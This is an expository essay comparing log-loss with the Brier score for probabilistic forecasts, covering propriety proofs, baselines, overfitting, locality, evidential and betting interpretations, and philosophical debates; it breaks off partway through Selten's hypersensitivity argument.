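# Log-loss as a scoring rule for probabilistic forecasts: what it rewards and how it behaves on sparse outcomes

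## How log-loss scores a forecast

Log-loss scores a probabilistic forecast by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets a log-loss of −ln 0.7, or 0.357, if it rains and −ln 0.3, or 1.204, if it stays dry. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best possible score, zero, only by giving the actual outcome a probability of 100%.

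The statistician I. J. Good proposed log-loss in 1952. Statisticians usually call it the logarithmic score, meteorologists the ignorance score and machine-learning researchers cross-entropy. Its main rival, the Brier score, was proposed in 1950 by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Of two large public forecasting sites, Metaculus scores its users with the logarithmic rule and Good Judgment Open uses Brier's, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Authors use different signs for the logarithmic score, which causes some confusion. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats a score as a reward to be maximised, so its logarithmic score is ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, while log-loss is −ln q. Most recent work treats scores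 as losses.

### One case and many

A discrete outcome takes one value from a list, such as rain or no rain, or win, draw or loss. A probabilistic forecast of an outcome with K possible values is a set of K probabilities, none of them negative, that add up to 1. If the forecaster gave probability qⱼ to outcome j, and j occurs, then

log-loss = −ln qⱼ

With two outcomes a single number q, the probability of the event, is enough. Write y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. Then

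log-loss = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

One of the two terms in the log-loss formula is always zero, and the other is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses the example of a football match in which Brazil beats Ghana. A forecaster who gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss has a log-loss of 0.69. A forecaster who gave 50% to a win and 50% to a draw gets the same score, because log-loss depends only on the probability given to the actual result. A forecaster who gave the win 55% does slightly better, at 0.60.

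Log-loss over N cases is usually summarised by its mean. The likelihood of a data set under a model is the probability the model assigns to those data. For independent cases, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual outcomes, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the mean log-loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by N. This also holds without independence if the forecaster makes each forecast knowing all the earlier outcomes, because the product is still the joint probability of the whole sequence. Choosing parameters to minimise mean log-loss on a data set is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model.

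Log-loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report log-loss in bits, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

### Four forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gave four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. All but the third happened.

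| Forecast q | Outcome | Probability of what happened | Log-loss | Brier score | More likely side right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.160 | yes |
| 0.20 | no | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.040 | yes |
| 0.05 | yes | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.903 | no |
| Mean | | | 0.959 | 0.278 | 3 of 4 |

The mean log-loss is 0.959, and the single miss accounts for 78% of the total. The mean can also be calculated from the product of the four probabilities in the third column, which is 0.0216. −ln 0.0216 is 3.835, and a quarter of that is 0.959. Someone who said 50% every time would have a product of 0.0625, which means they would have given this run of outcomes 2.9 times the probability that the forecaster did.

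The Brier score for a yes/no event is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (q − y)². Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squares over both classes, rain and no rain, so his scores are twice the ones here. In this example the miss makes up an even larger share of the Brier total (81%) than of the log-loss total. But the Brier score for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, whereas log-loss has no upper limit and is infinite when the forecast gave zero probability to what happened.

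Accuracy is the share of cases in which the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurred. Here it is 3 of 4, and it would still be 3 of 4 if the forecaster had said 0.51 instead of 0.9, or 0.49 instead of 0.05.

### Proper scoring rules

Brier worried that weather forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could shade their forecasts to suit the grading, which he called "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the one she reports. The rule is proper if no report gives her a better expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one.

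Some scoring rules that look sensible reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, discuss a linear score, which is the probability she gave to what happened, with no logarithm. Suppose she believes a yes/no event has a 60% chance of happening. If she reports 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she reports 100%, it is 0.6, so she expects to score better by exaggerating.

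Log-loss is strictly proper, and the proof for two outcomes takes a few lines. If the event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, her expected log-loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Add and subtract p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the expression splits in two:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) is the entropy, the expected log-loss of a forecaster who reports p itself. It does not contain q, so nothing she reports can change it. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss she expects from reporting q. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Then

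−KL(p‖q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0

and equality holds only when q = p. The true probability minimises expected log-loss, and it is the only minimiser. The same argument works for K outcomes, with sums over all K.

If a forecaster believes the probability is p = 0.3 but reports q = 0.1, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.154, so the expected loss is 0.765. Reporting 0.3 would remove the divergence, about a fifth of that loss.

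The Brier score splits in the same way, into p(1 − p) and (q − p)², so it is also strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 60% does equally well by reporting 51% or 99%.

The p in this derivation can be a true chance or just the forecaster's belief. Bröcker and Smith insist on the second reading. They treat propriety as a matter of consistency, because a rule that is not proper can rank another forecast above yours even when you calculate the expected scores from your own probabilities. Propriety in this sense doesn't depend on whether tomorrow's rain has a "true" probability.

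Because the entropy of real events is unknown, nobody can tell from a log-loss alone whether a forecaster has reached the best possible value, as Roulston and Smith (2002) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*. The difference between two forecasters' log-losses on the same cases is easier to interpret, because the entropy is common to both and cancels. For this reason, *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) compares its two weather models by the plain difference of their log scores.

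### What counts as a good number

A log-loss of 0.3 may be good or poor, depending on the events. Forecasts that give every outcome equal probability provide useful baselines. Saying 50% on every yes/no question scores ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever happens. An equal split over K outcomes scores ln K, which is 1.10 for the three results of a football match and 4.61 for a hundred outcomes.

The best constant forecast is a stricter standard. If the event occurred in a fraction f of the cases, a forecaster who always said q has a mean log-loss of −f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q). This is the expression from the derivation above with f in place of p, so the best q is the base rate f, and its score is the entropy of the base rate, H(f). H(f) is 0.611 for a base rate of 30%, 0.325 for 10% and 0.056 for 1%. A log-loss of 0.3 on events that happen one time in a hundred is therefore far worse than the score from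 always forecasting 1%.

The four forecasts above score 0.959, worse than the coin-flipper and worse than a constant forecast of 75%, which would have scored 0.562. The comparison with 75% is a little unfair, since no one knew beforehand that three of the four events would happen. Knowing a period's base rate in advance already takes a little skill, and Brier made the same point with ten days on which it rained three times. The best constant forecast was 30%, but a forecaster working from climate records might have said 20%. The 20% forecast has a log-loss of 0.639, against 0.611 for the 30% forecast, and a one-term Brier score of 0.22, against 0.21.

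The baseline depends on the base rate, so raw scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. MacKay considers rescaling each score by its baseline and concludes that there is no fair way to compare tournaments whose events have different frequencies.

### Why the test cases must be new

A model scores better on the outcomes it was fitted to than on new ones. If it has k parameters fitted by maximum likelihood to N cases, its mean log-loss is about k/N lower on those cases than on new ones.

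A model with one fitted parameter shows why log-loss tends to be lower on the cases used for fitting than on new ones. Suppose an event has probability p, and a modeller estimates it by the frequency f in N independent cases. On those cases, f has a mean log-loss of H(f), while the true p would have scored worse, at H(f) + KL(f‖p). On new cases, f has the worse expected loss, H(p) + KL(p‖f), compared with H(p) for the true probability. When f is close to p, both divergences are roughly (f − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Since the variance of f is p(1 − p)/N, each divergence averages about 1/(2N), so the average gap between the loss on old and new cases is about 1/N.

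Each further parameter adds the same amount. *The fine-structure of volatility feedback I* (2012), a paper on financial volatility, states that in general, with M parameters and n observations, the average log-likelihood is M/(2n) too high in sample and M/(2n) too low out of sample. The Akaike information criterion, a common tool for choosing between models, uses the same correction. It subtracts M from the total log-likelihood and multiplies the result by −2.

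With 50 parameters and 1,000 cases, the gap is 0.05 nats per case. This changes the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by a factor of about 1.05, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

Subtracting k/N can sometimes replace scoring on new data. But Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, warn that such corrections are right at best on average, not for any particular data set, and that counting parameters fails once a model has informative priors or a hierarchical structure, which tend to reduce overfitting. The count k also leaves out the fitting that happens when an analyst uses the data to choose the best of twenty models. Faraway (2018), in *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, treats this "data re-use" as a separate problem. He found the harm hard to predict and sometimes large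 enough to outweigh the gains from using all the data. The safe course is to score a model on cases that were not used to fit or choose it, though this leaves fewer cases to learn from.

The out-of-sample log-likelihood is the mean log probability that a model assigns to the observed outcomes in cases that were not used to fit it. People who forecast future events meet this condition automatically if they record their probabilities before the outcome is known.

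### Three ways for outcomes to be sparse

Even clean test data may hold little information per outcome. This happens in three different situations, all called "sparse."

When events are rare, a few cases can account for most of the total log-loss. Suppose 1,000 test cases contain 10 events, and a forecaster assigns a probability of 1% to every case. Her loss is 0.010 on each case without an event and 4.605 on each case with one, so the 10 events make up 82% of her total loss.

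When there are a thousand possible outcomes and 500 test cases, at least half the outcomes never appear in the test, and log-loss uses only one of the thousand stated probabilities in each case. This sparsity doesn't require a rare event, since some outcome occurs every time. The forecaster's difficulty is putting sensible probabilities on outcomes she may never have seen.

The number of resolved cases may also be small. Twenty questions at close to even odds are each about as informative as a yes/no question can be, but with only twenty, one event that was forecast at 5% adds 0.15 to the mean. The four-forecast example is an extreme case. Bröcker and Smith note that the number of forecast–outcome pairs strongly affects whether a result is significant, whichever score one uses.

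If thirty independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 21% probability that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who gave every event a 0.1% chance has a mean log-loss of 0.001, while one who gave the correct 5% has 0.051.

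## The case for log-loss

Log-loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, meaning that both reward honest forecasts, so the case for log-loss needs other grounds. Its supporters stress that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and that its values can be read as strength of evidence, message length or the growth of a gambler's money. In *Rational Decisions*, a 1951 lecture published in 1952, Good proposed the rule as a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. He also suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with its score.

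### Locality

A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With two possible outcomes, every score is local, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. With three or more, log-loss and its constant multiples are the only proper local rules. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) proved this in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, while studying how to score students who answer test questions with probabilities.

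The proof is short. Let f(q) be the loss when the actual outcome had forecast probability q, with f(1) = 0. Three outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, so the expected loss is

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃)

For a proper rule this is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. Start from that forecast and move a tiny amount of probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1, leaving outcome 3 alone. At a minimum a tiny move makes no difference, so

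p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂)

where f′ is the slope of f. The probabilities p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. So x·f′(x) must take the same value at every x between 0 and 1. (Even 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1, can each be compared with 0.1.) If that value is −a, then f′(x) = −a/x and f(x) = −a ln x.

The proof needs at least three outcomes. With only two, p₂ is always 1 − p₁, so the condition links the slope at 0.3, for example, only with the slope at 0.7. The Brier score meets this weaker condition because its loss is (1 − q)², so q·f′(q) is −2q(1 − q), which is the same at q and 1 − q. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer log-loss on yes/no questions.

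Shuford and colleagues assumed that f has a slope everywhere. McCutcheon (2019), in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary. He assumes only that f falls as q rises and that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss, with no ties. He compares how far f falls over short steps at different probabilities and finds that the falls at any two places must be in a nearly fixed ratio. A sudden drop at one probability would therefore force a comparable drop at every other, but a finite function can't drop that much at infinitely many points. With only two outcomes, sudden drops are possible. McCutcheon's example adds a penalty to the Brier score. The penalty is 0 if the actual outcome had a probability above two-thirds, 1 if it had between one-third and two-thirds, and 3 if it had less. The resulting score has jumps but is still strictly proper.

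The theorem has a counterpart for quantities such as temperature, where a forecast is a probability density. Gneiting and Raftery report that Bernardo proved in 1979 that every proper local loss for such forecasts is a multiple of −ln of the density at the actual value, plus a term the forecaster can't affect. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) uses a constraint on the scientist's utility function to show that designing an experiment to maximise expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility.

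The usual argument for a local score is that non-local scores give odd results. With more than two outcomes, the Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors over all of them. Suppose there are three outcomes and the first occurs. A forecaster who said (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) has a Brier loss of 0.406, and one who said (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a loss of 0.5. The second forecaster has the worse Brier loss even though she gave the actual outcome more probability. Her log-loss is better, at 0.693 against 0.734. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, expects that students would find the Brier result unfair in an exam. He also thinks a local rule is easier to explain, because one simple chart can show a student every possible score.

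McCutcheon gives a sharper example. Someone tosses a possibly biased coin and, if it lands tails, rolls a possibly biased die. The three outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's forecast is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks the chance is one in two. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier loss is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy scores worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Both have a log-loss of 0.357.

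An opponent can answer that spreading probability evenly over the outcomes that didn't happen is good in itself. The philosopher James M. Joyce defended a requirement that the average of two equally inaccurate forecasts should count as more accurate than either. Beatrice's forecast is the average of Amy's and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but log-loss gives all three the same score, so it fails the requirement. Joyce argued that it is harmful to shift someone's beliefs at random, with equal chances of moving them towards the truth and away from it. McCutcheon agrees with this reasoning, and log-loss meets the requirement when there are two outcomes. But he says that moving probability between two false outcomes moves nobody towards the truth or away from it.

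Bernardo's view of locality was that when we judge a scientist's conclusions, we should count "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable, and atmospheric scientists have instead proposed scores that give credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 20°, a forecaster who put most of her probability on 21° did better in an obvious sense than one who put it on 35°, but log-loss gives them the same score if both gave 20° the same probability. This seems a real weakness for outcomes with a natural order. Amy's unrolled die has no such order, so the case for locality is stronger there.

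### Log-loss as evidence

If two forecasters fix their forecasts in advance, the difference between their total log-losses is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the full sequence of outcomes. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which new data multiply the odds between two hypotheses under Bayes' theorem. I. J. Good called its logarithm the weight of evidence.

A gap of 3 nats therefore multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. If one of two forecasters has the right probabilities, someone who starts out undecided between them should end up about 95% confident in the one with the lower loss. At 0.03 nats per case, it takes 100 cases to reach that gap. By this standard, the coin-flipper's lead in the opening example, a factor of 2.9, is weak evidence.

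The total log-loss of a model that updates after every case is also a weight of evidence. A model with unknown parameters assigns the data a probability averaged over the prior distribution of those parameters. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1984 result by Dawid that, for data that arrive in order, this average equals the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each case after learning from all the earlier ones.

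Bickel credits Winkler with the observation that log-loss is the only proper rule that agrees with the likelihood principle. Under this principle, data bear on competing hypotheses only through the probabilities the hypotheses gave to what was observed. If two rival hypotheses forecast (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the first outcome occurs, the evidence favours the second forecast by a factor of 1.04, but the Brier score favours the first.

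McCutcheon argues from the premise that a forecast should count as more accurate exactly when the evidence confirms it more. A referee objected that the argument covers only forecasts that might be the true probabilities, because no evidence can confirm a forecast already known to be wrong. McCutcheon replies that a score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on what anyone knows, so a rule justified for forecasts that might be true must also apply to the others. The reply works for readers who accept the premise. Reinhard Selten, who defends the Brier score, accepts the link between log-loss and likelihood but still rejects log-loss.

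Treating a log-loss gap as evidence for one forecaster over another has limits. Odds of 20 to 1 between two forecasters don't show that either is any good. Log-losses also can't be summed as evidence when the outcomes are related and the forecaster doesn't update between them. This happens with forecasts for fifty American states in one presidential election, all made on the same evening, because a polling error in one state tends to appear in others. In the extreme case where every question appears twice, a gap of 3 nats becomes 6, and odds of 20 to 1 become 400 to 1 with no new information.

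When each forecast does take account of earlier results, the log-losses add up to exactly the log-loss on the full set of results. The Brier score lacks this property. McCutcheon imagines a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results. That is about nine billion billion, too many for anyone to write down a probability for each. But a forecaster can give a probability for each match once she knows who is playing, and those 63 probabilities are enough to calculate her log-loss on the full set. Calculating the Brier loss on the full set would take all 2⁶³ probabilities.

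Adding up the Brier losses match by match is a shortcut that can change the ranking. In McCutcheon's example, it rains in both New York and Tokyo. One forecaster gave each city a 1/2 chance of rain, and the other gave New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. Both treated the cities as independent.

| Score | Said 1/2 and 1/2 | Said 1/3 and 4/5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, added up city by city | 0.500 | 0.484 |
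| Brier, over the four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log-loss, by either method | 1.386 | 1.322 |

With the Brier score, the winner depends on whether you treat the evening's weather as two questions or one. With log-loss it doesn't matter.

### Log-loss as message length

Suppose a friend knows tomorrow's weather and wants to send it to you in as few binary digits as possible. You have agreed on a forecast that gives sun a probability of 1/2, cloud 1/4, and rain and snow 1/8 each. A good code uses shorter messages for likelier outcomes, such as 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The message for an outcome with forecast probability q has −log₂ q digits, which is the log-loss in bits if that outcome occurs. Roulston and Smith define their score this way, as the number of bits someone with the forecast still needs to identify the outcome.

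If the forecast is right, the average message is 1.75 bits, against 2 bits for a code that ignores the forecast and uses two digits for everything. If the four kinds of weather are in fact equally likely, the average rises to 2.25 bits, so using the forecast is worse than ignoring it. The extra 0.25 bits, or 0.173 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, which is the average length added by designing the code around the wrong probabilities.

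For most forecasts −log₂ q isn't a whole number, so the message for a single outcome can't have exactly that length. Codes that pack a long run of outcomes into one message get within a bit or two of the run's total −log₂ q. Roulston and Smith only need such a code to exist, so they treat its details as unimportant.

McCutcheon explains where the logarithm comes from with a game in which you find a number between 1 and 1,024 by asking yes/no questions. Asking whether it is above 512 halves the possibilities whatever the answer, which doubles the probability you give to the right number. Ten such questions multiply that probability by 1,024. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so each question adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Asking first whether the number is above 256 is riskier. One time in four the answer is no and you gain 1.386 nats, but the rest of the time you gain only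 0.288. The average gain is 0.562 nats, which is less than the 0.693 from asking about 512.

Someone who forecasts a 25% chance of rain learns 1.386 nats if it rains and 0.288 if it doesn't. McCutcheon writes of the forecaster that "the less he learns tomorrow, the more he knows today", so a good forecaster wants to learn as little as possible from the outcome.

### Log-loss as a gambler's growth rate

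A bookmaker sets odds that are fair according to his forecast, so a bet on outcome j, to which he gives probability gⱼ, pays 1/gⱼ times the stake. A gambler with forecast q divides all her money among the outcomes, staking a fraction qⱼ on outcome j. If j occurs, she loses the other stakes and her money multiplies by qⱼ/gⱼ. The logarithm of that multiple is −ln gⱼ − (−ln qⱼ), the bookmaker's log-loss minus hers.

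Over many bets the multiples compound, so their logarithms add. If the gambler's total log-loss is 3 nats lower than the bookmaker's, she ends with about 20 times the money she started with. The Bayes factor is also about 20, since both are the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the run of outcomes. Given what she believes, staking in proportion to her probabilities also maximizes her long-run growth. Her expected growth depends on her stakes w only through the sum of pⱼ ln wⱼ, which is largest at w = p because log-loss is proper.

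Roulston and Smith applied this to forecasts of whether each day's temperature at Heathrow airport would be above or below the seasonal average, over almost two years from February 1999. They took the probabilities from the European weather centre's 51 parallel simulations. For forecasts up to three days ahead, the mean log-loss was about 0.63 bits (0.44 nats), against 1 bit for someone with no forecast. A gambler using the forecasts to bet at even odds would have increased her money by about 29% per bet, compounded. The advantage shrank at longer range and had disappeared by day nine. Hagedorn and Smith (2009) developed the idea into Weather Roulette, which reports a forecast's skill as an effective daily interest rate for audiences unfamiliar with bits.

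A bookmaker who chooses a model by Brier score can lose money to a gambler who chooses one by log-loss. In Roulston and Smith's example, an event has a true probability of 25%, and one model forecasts 5% while another forecasts 47.5%. The 5% forecast is closer to 25%, so it has the better expected Brier score, but its expected log-loss is 0.787, against 0.669 for the other. If the bookmaker sets odds from the 5% forecast and the gambler bets using the 47.5% forecast, the gambler's money grows by about 12.5% per bet on average.

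The betting interpretation applies only to someone who can spread money over the outcomes as she likes. Roulston and Smith point out that many users of forecasts can't. A council deciding whether to grit a road may have two options. A forecast's value to the council depends on whether it changes that choice, and a gambler's growth rate is a poor measure of this.

### What log-loss rewards

A forecaster can have a poor log-loss for two quite different reasons, and splitting the expected log-loss shows how much each one costs. Group the cases by the probability the forecaster gave, so that all the cases where she said 20% are together. In a given group let q be her forecast and p the true frequency of the event, and let f be the base rate over all cases. The expected log-loss within the group is H(p) + KL(p‖q), as before. Averaged over groups, H(p) equals H(f) minus the average of KL(p‖f),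 because the p's average out to f. So

expected log-loss = H(f) − average of KL(p‖f) + average of KL(p‖q)

H(f) is the log-loss of the best constant forecast. The average of KL(p‖f) is the resolution, which measures how far the true frequencies in the forecaster's groups differ from the base rate. The average of KL(p‖q) is the miscalibration, the loss added by stating probabilities that differ from the true frequencies.

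Suppose half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The base rate is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693. A forecaster who gives each case its true probability has a resolution of 0.368 and no miscalibration, so she scores 0.325. A forecaster who always says 50% is also perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so she scores 0.693.

If the forecaster instead says 0.99 and 0.01, her resolution is still 0.368, because she sorts the cases as well as before, but miscalibration adds 0.144 to her loss, bringing it to 0.470. Underconfident forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 would add 0.116. Anyone who knows her habits can easily correct her overconfidence by reading her 99% as 90%. No relabelling can help the forecaster who always says 50%, because her forecasts contain no information about which case is which.

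The Brier score splits in the same way. In this example, the base rate contributes 0.25, resolution subtracts 0.16, and forecasting 0.99 and 0.01 adds 0.008. The split is therefore no argument for log-loss, but log-loss penalizes overconfidence proportionally more. Compared with the calibrated forecaster's scores, overconfidence raises log-loss by 44% and the Brier score by 9%.

With real data, the split is exact if p is the observed frequency in each group, but it is informative only when the groups are large. If every forecast is different, each group holds one case, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the whole loss appears as miscalibration.

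### Ruling out a false hypothesis

Philosophers who use scoring rules to measure the accuracy of beliefs have found another problem with the Brier score. In one example, a detective gives Tom, Dick and Harry probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 of having committed a murder, and Tom is the murderer. She then finds proof that Harry is innocent but learns nothing about which of the other two did it. She keeps the ratio between Tom and Dick, so her probabilities become 1/6, 5/6 and 0. Ruling out an innocent man lowers her log-loss from 2.30 to 1.79 but raises her summed Brier loss from 1.22 to 1.39.

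Lewis and Fallis (2021) consider this absurd in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*. They propose a principle, Elimination, that ruling out a false hypothesis while keeping the others in proportion always makes beliefs more accurate. Log-loss satisfies it because the true hypothesis always gains probability. They also show that the problem can persist through a long investigation. Suppose each of ten false suspects has three times the probability of the true one. As the detective clears nine of them one by one, her Brier loss rises from 1.03 to 1.125, and it falls only when she clears the last. Her log-loss falls at every step, from 3.43 to 1.39 after nine are cleared and to zero after the tenth.

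Lewis and Fallis reject the natural defence of the Brier score, which is that the detective was unlucky. The score is proper, so by her own probabilities she expected the evidence about Harry to improve her score, but it didn't. They reply that evidence can mislead when it makes a false hypothesis look better than the true one, as when five heads in a row make a fair coin look biased. The proof of Harry's innocence was true and did not change the relative probabilities of Tom and Dick.

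Such cases may be common in science, where experiments often decide between two leading theories that are both wrong. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, cite the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which ruled out a stationary ether and left physicists to choose between an ether that the Earth drags along and no ether at all. For a physicist who began with 4% on no ether and 48% on each kind of ether, the Brier loss rises from 1.38 to 1.70. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson guessed these initial probabilities, but a wide range of guesses gives the same result. Another of their examples, about studies that ruled out vaccines as a cause of autism, fails because the rise in Brier loss comes from rounding. Without rounding, the loss falls from 0.555 to 0.554. The example works if the scientist started with 1% on vaccines instead of 5%.

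Elimination doesn't single out log-loss, because the spherical score, another proper rule, also satisfies it. Log-loss satisfies it only when scored once, on the full list of suspects. Some people instead score each suspect as a separate yes/no question and add up the results, and Lewis and Fallis show that this version fails. For example, if the suspects' probabilities are 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 and the first is guilty, clearing the third raises the total loss from 3.80 to 3.89.

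Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that the whole distribution matters. Some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, and ruling out a false hypothesis close to the truth can leave someone worse off. In his example, the statements A, B and C are all true. Someone gives 80% to "B and C are true and A is false", 19% to "only A is true", and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other three combinations in which A is true. After learning that A is true, she gives 95% to "only A is true", and her confidence in B and in C drops from 81% to 3%. Her log-loss over the combinations improves from 5.7 to 4.1, but Dunn thinks she is worse off.

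A defender of log-loss can answer that the forecaster was already badly wrong about what would follow if A were true. She had always given B a 3% chance conditional on A, and learning A only revealed this. Lewis and Fallis answer differently. They accept that nearness to the truth can matter, but hold that it is separate from accuracy and irrelevant to the case of Tom, Dick and Harry, since none of them is nearer to being the murderer than another.

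Dunn and others have suggested giving extra weight to the basic statements, so that a Brier score takes nearness to the truth into account. Lewis and colleagues tested this on two historical cases. The weighting works for Semmelweis, who showed in the 1840s that hand-washing prevents childbed fever. His theory of "cadaveric particles" was false, but at least nearer the truth than the bad air theory it replaced. The weighting fails for Foucault's 1850 measurements of the speed of light, where the weighted Brier loss still rises from 1.31 to 1.90. Those measurements ruled out Newton's particles in favour of Huygens's waves, but light is no more purely a wave than purely a particle.

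Dunn also has an objection that doesn't depend on nearness. When the detective clears Harry, most of his probability goes to Dick, so she becomes much more confident in a falsehood. Lewis and Fallis grant that it can be worse to concentrate probability on one false hypothesis, but they deny that this outweighs what she gained. The disagreement is clearest when the truth starts with almost no probability. If it goes from 0.001 to 0.002 while a false hypothesis goes from 0.4995 to 0.998, the truth has gained a thousandth and the falsehood almost a half. Lewis and Fallis say that both have doubled, and that ratios matter rather than differences, because evidence that is neutral between two hypotheses leaves their ratio unchanged. The Brier score is based on differences, so it gets much worse.

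## The case for the Brier score

One section of the US Weather Bureau tried Brier's score for several months on experimental rain forecasts before he published it. Brier attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence. He warned that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". The ten forecasts in his worked example have a mean loss of 0.095 on the one-term scale, less than half the 0.21 of the best constant forecast.

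Other formulas give forecasters the same incentive to be honest, and Brier didn't argue that squaring the errors was better than any of them. The best-known argument for squaring came almost fifty years later from the economist Reinhard Selten.

### Selten's four axioms

Economists often want to know which of two theories better predicted how likely people were to make various choices in an experiment. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, sets four requirements for a score that compares such predictions. The order of the outcomes must not matter. Adding an outcome with zero probability must not change the score. The rule must be proper. Finally, the extra expected loss from forecasting q when p is true must equal the extra expected loss from forecasting p when q is true, a requirement Selten calls neutrality.

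Log-loss meets the other three requirements but fails neutrality. Suppose one theory gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If the 50% theory is true, the 1% theory has a log-loss gap of 1.61. If the 1% theory is true, the 50% theory has a gap of only 0.64. The Brier gap is 0.49², or 0.240, either way. Selten defends neutrality on grounds of fairness. Exactly one of the two theories is right, nobody knows which, and he sees no reason to count a theory as further from the truth because of its position among the possible theories.

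The proof depends almost entirely on neutrality. Write S(p, i) for the loss of forecast p when outcome i occurs. A forecast that gives one outcome 100% has a loss of 0 if it is right and some finite loss b if it is wrong. The value of b is the same whichever outcomes are involved, because their order doesn't matter, and the same however many outcomes are listed, because adding outcomes with zero probability doesn't change the loss.

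Now compare an ordinary forecast p with one that gives outcome i 100%. If i is certain to occur, p has a gap of S(p, i). If p is true, the other forecast is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ, so its gap is b(1 − pᵢ) − G, where G is the expected loss of p when p is true. Neutrality makes the two gaps equal:

S(p, i) = b(1 − pᵢ) − G

Average both sides over the outcomes, using the probabilities p. The left side becomes G, so 2G = b(1 − Σpⱼ²). Put this value of G back into the equation, and set b = 2 to fix the scale:

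S(p, i) = 1 − 2pᵢ + Σpⱼ²

This is the Brier score summed over all the outcomes. The proof, adapted from Selten's, comes from the blog post *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020). It doesn't need to assume propriety, because any symmetric rule of this kind is proper. Bickel notes that Savage had already shown in 1971 that the quadratic rule is the only one with a symmetric loss for two outcomes.

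According to the post, another advantage of the Brier score is that it doesn't matter whether you score only the basic outcomes, such as sun, rain and snow, or also combinations such as "rain or snow". The second total is always a fixed multiple of the first. With three outcomes, it is double.

### Hypersensitivity and zeros

Selten has two further complaints against log-loss, both about very small probabilities. He calls a rule hypersensitive if two forecasts can be as close together as you like, with every probability above zero, and still have an expected loss gap as large as you like. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster gives it a smaller probability x. Her log-loss gap is

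0.01 ln(0.01/x) + 0.99 ln(0.99/(1 − x))

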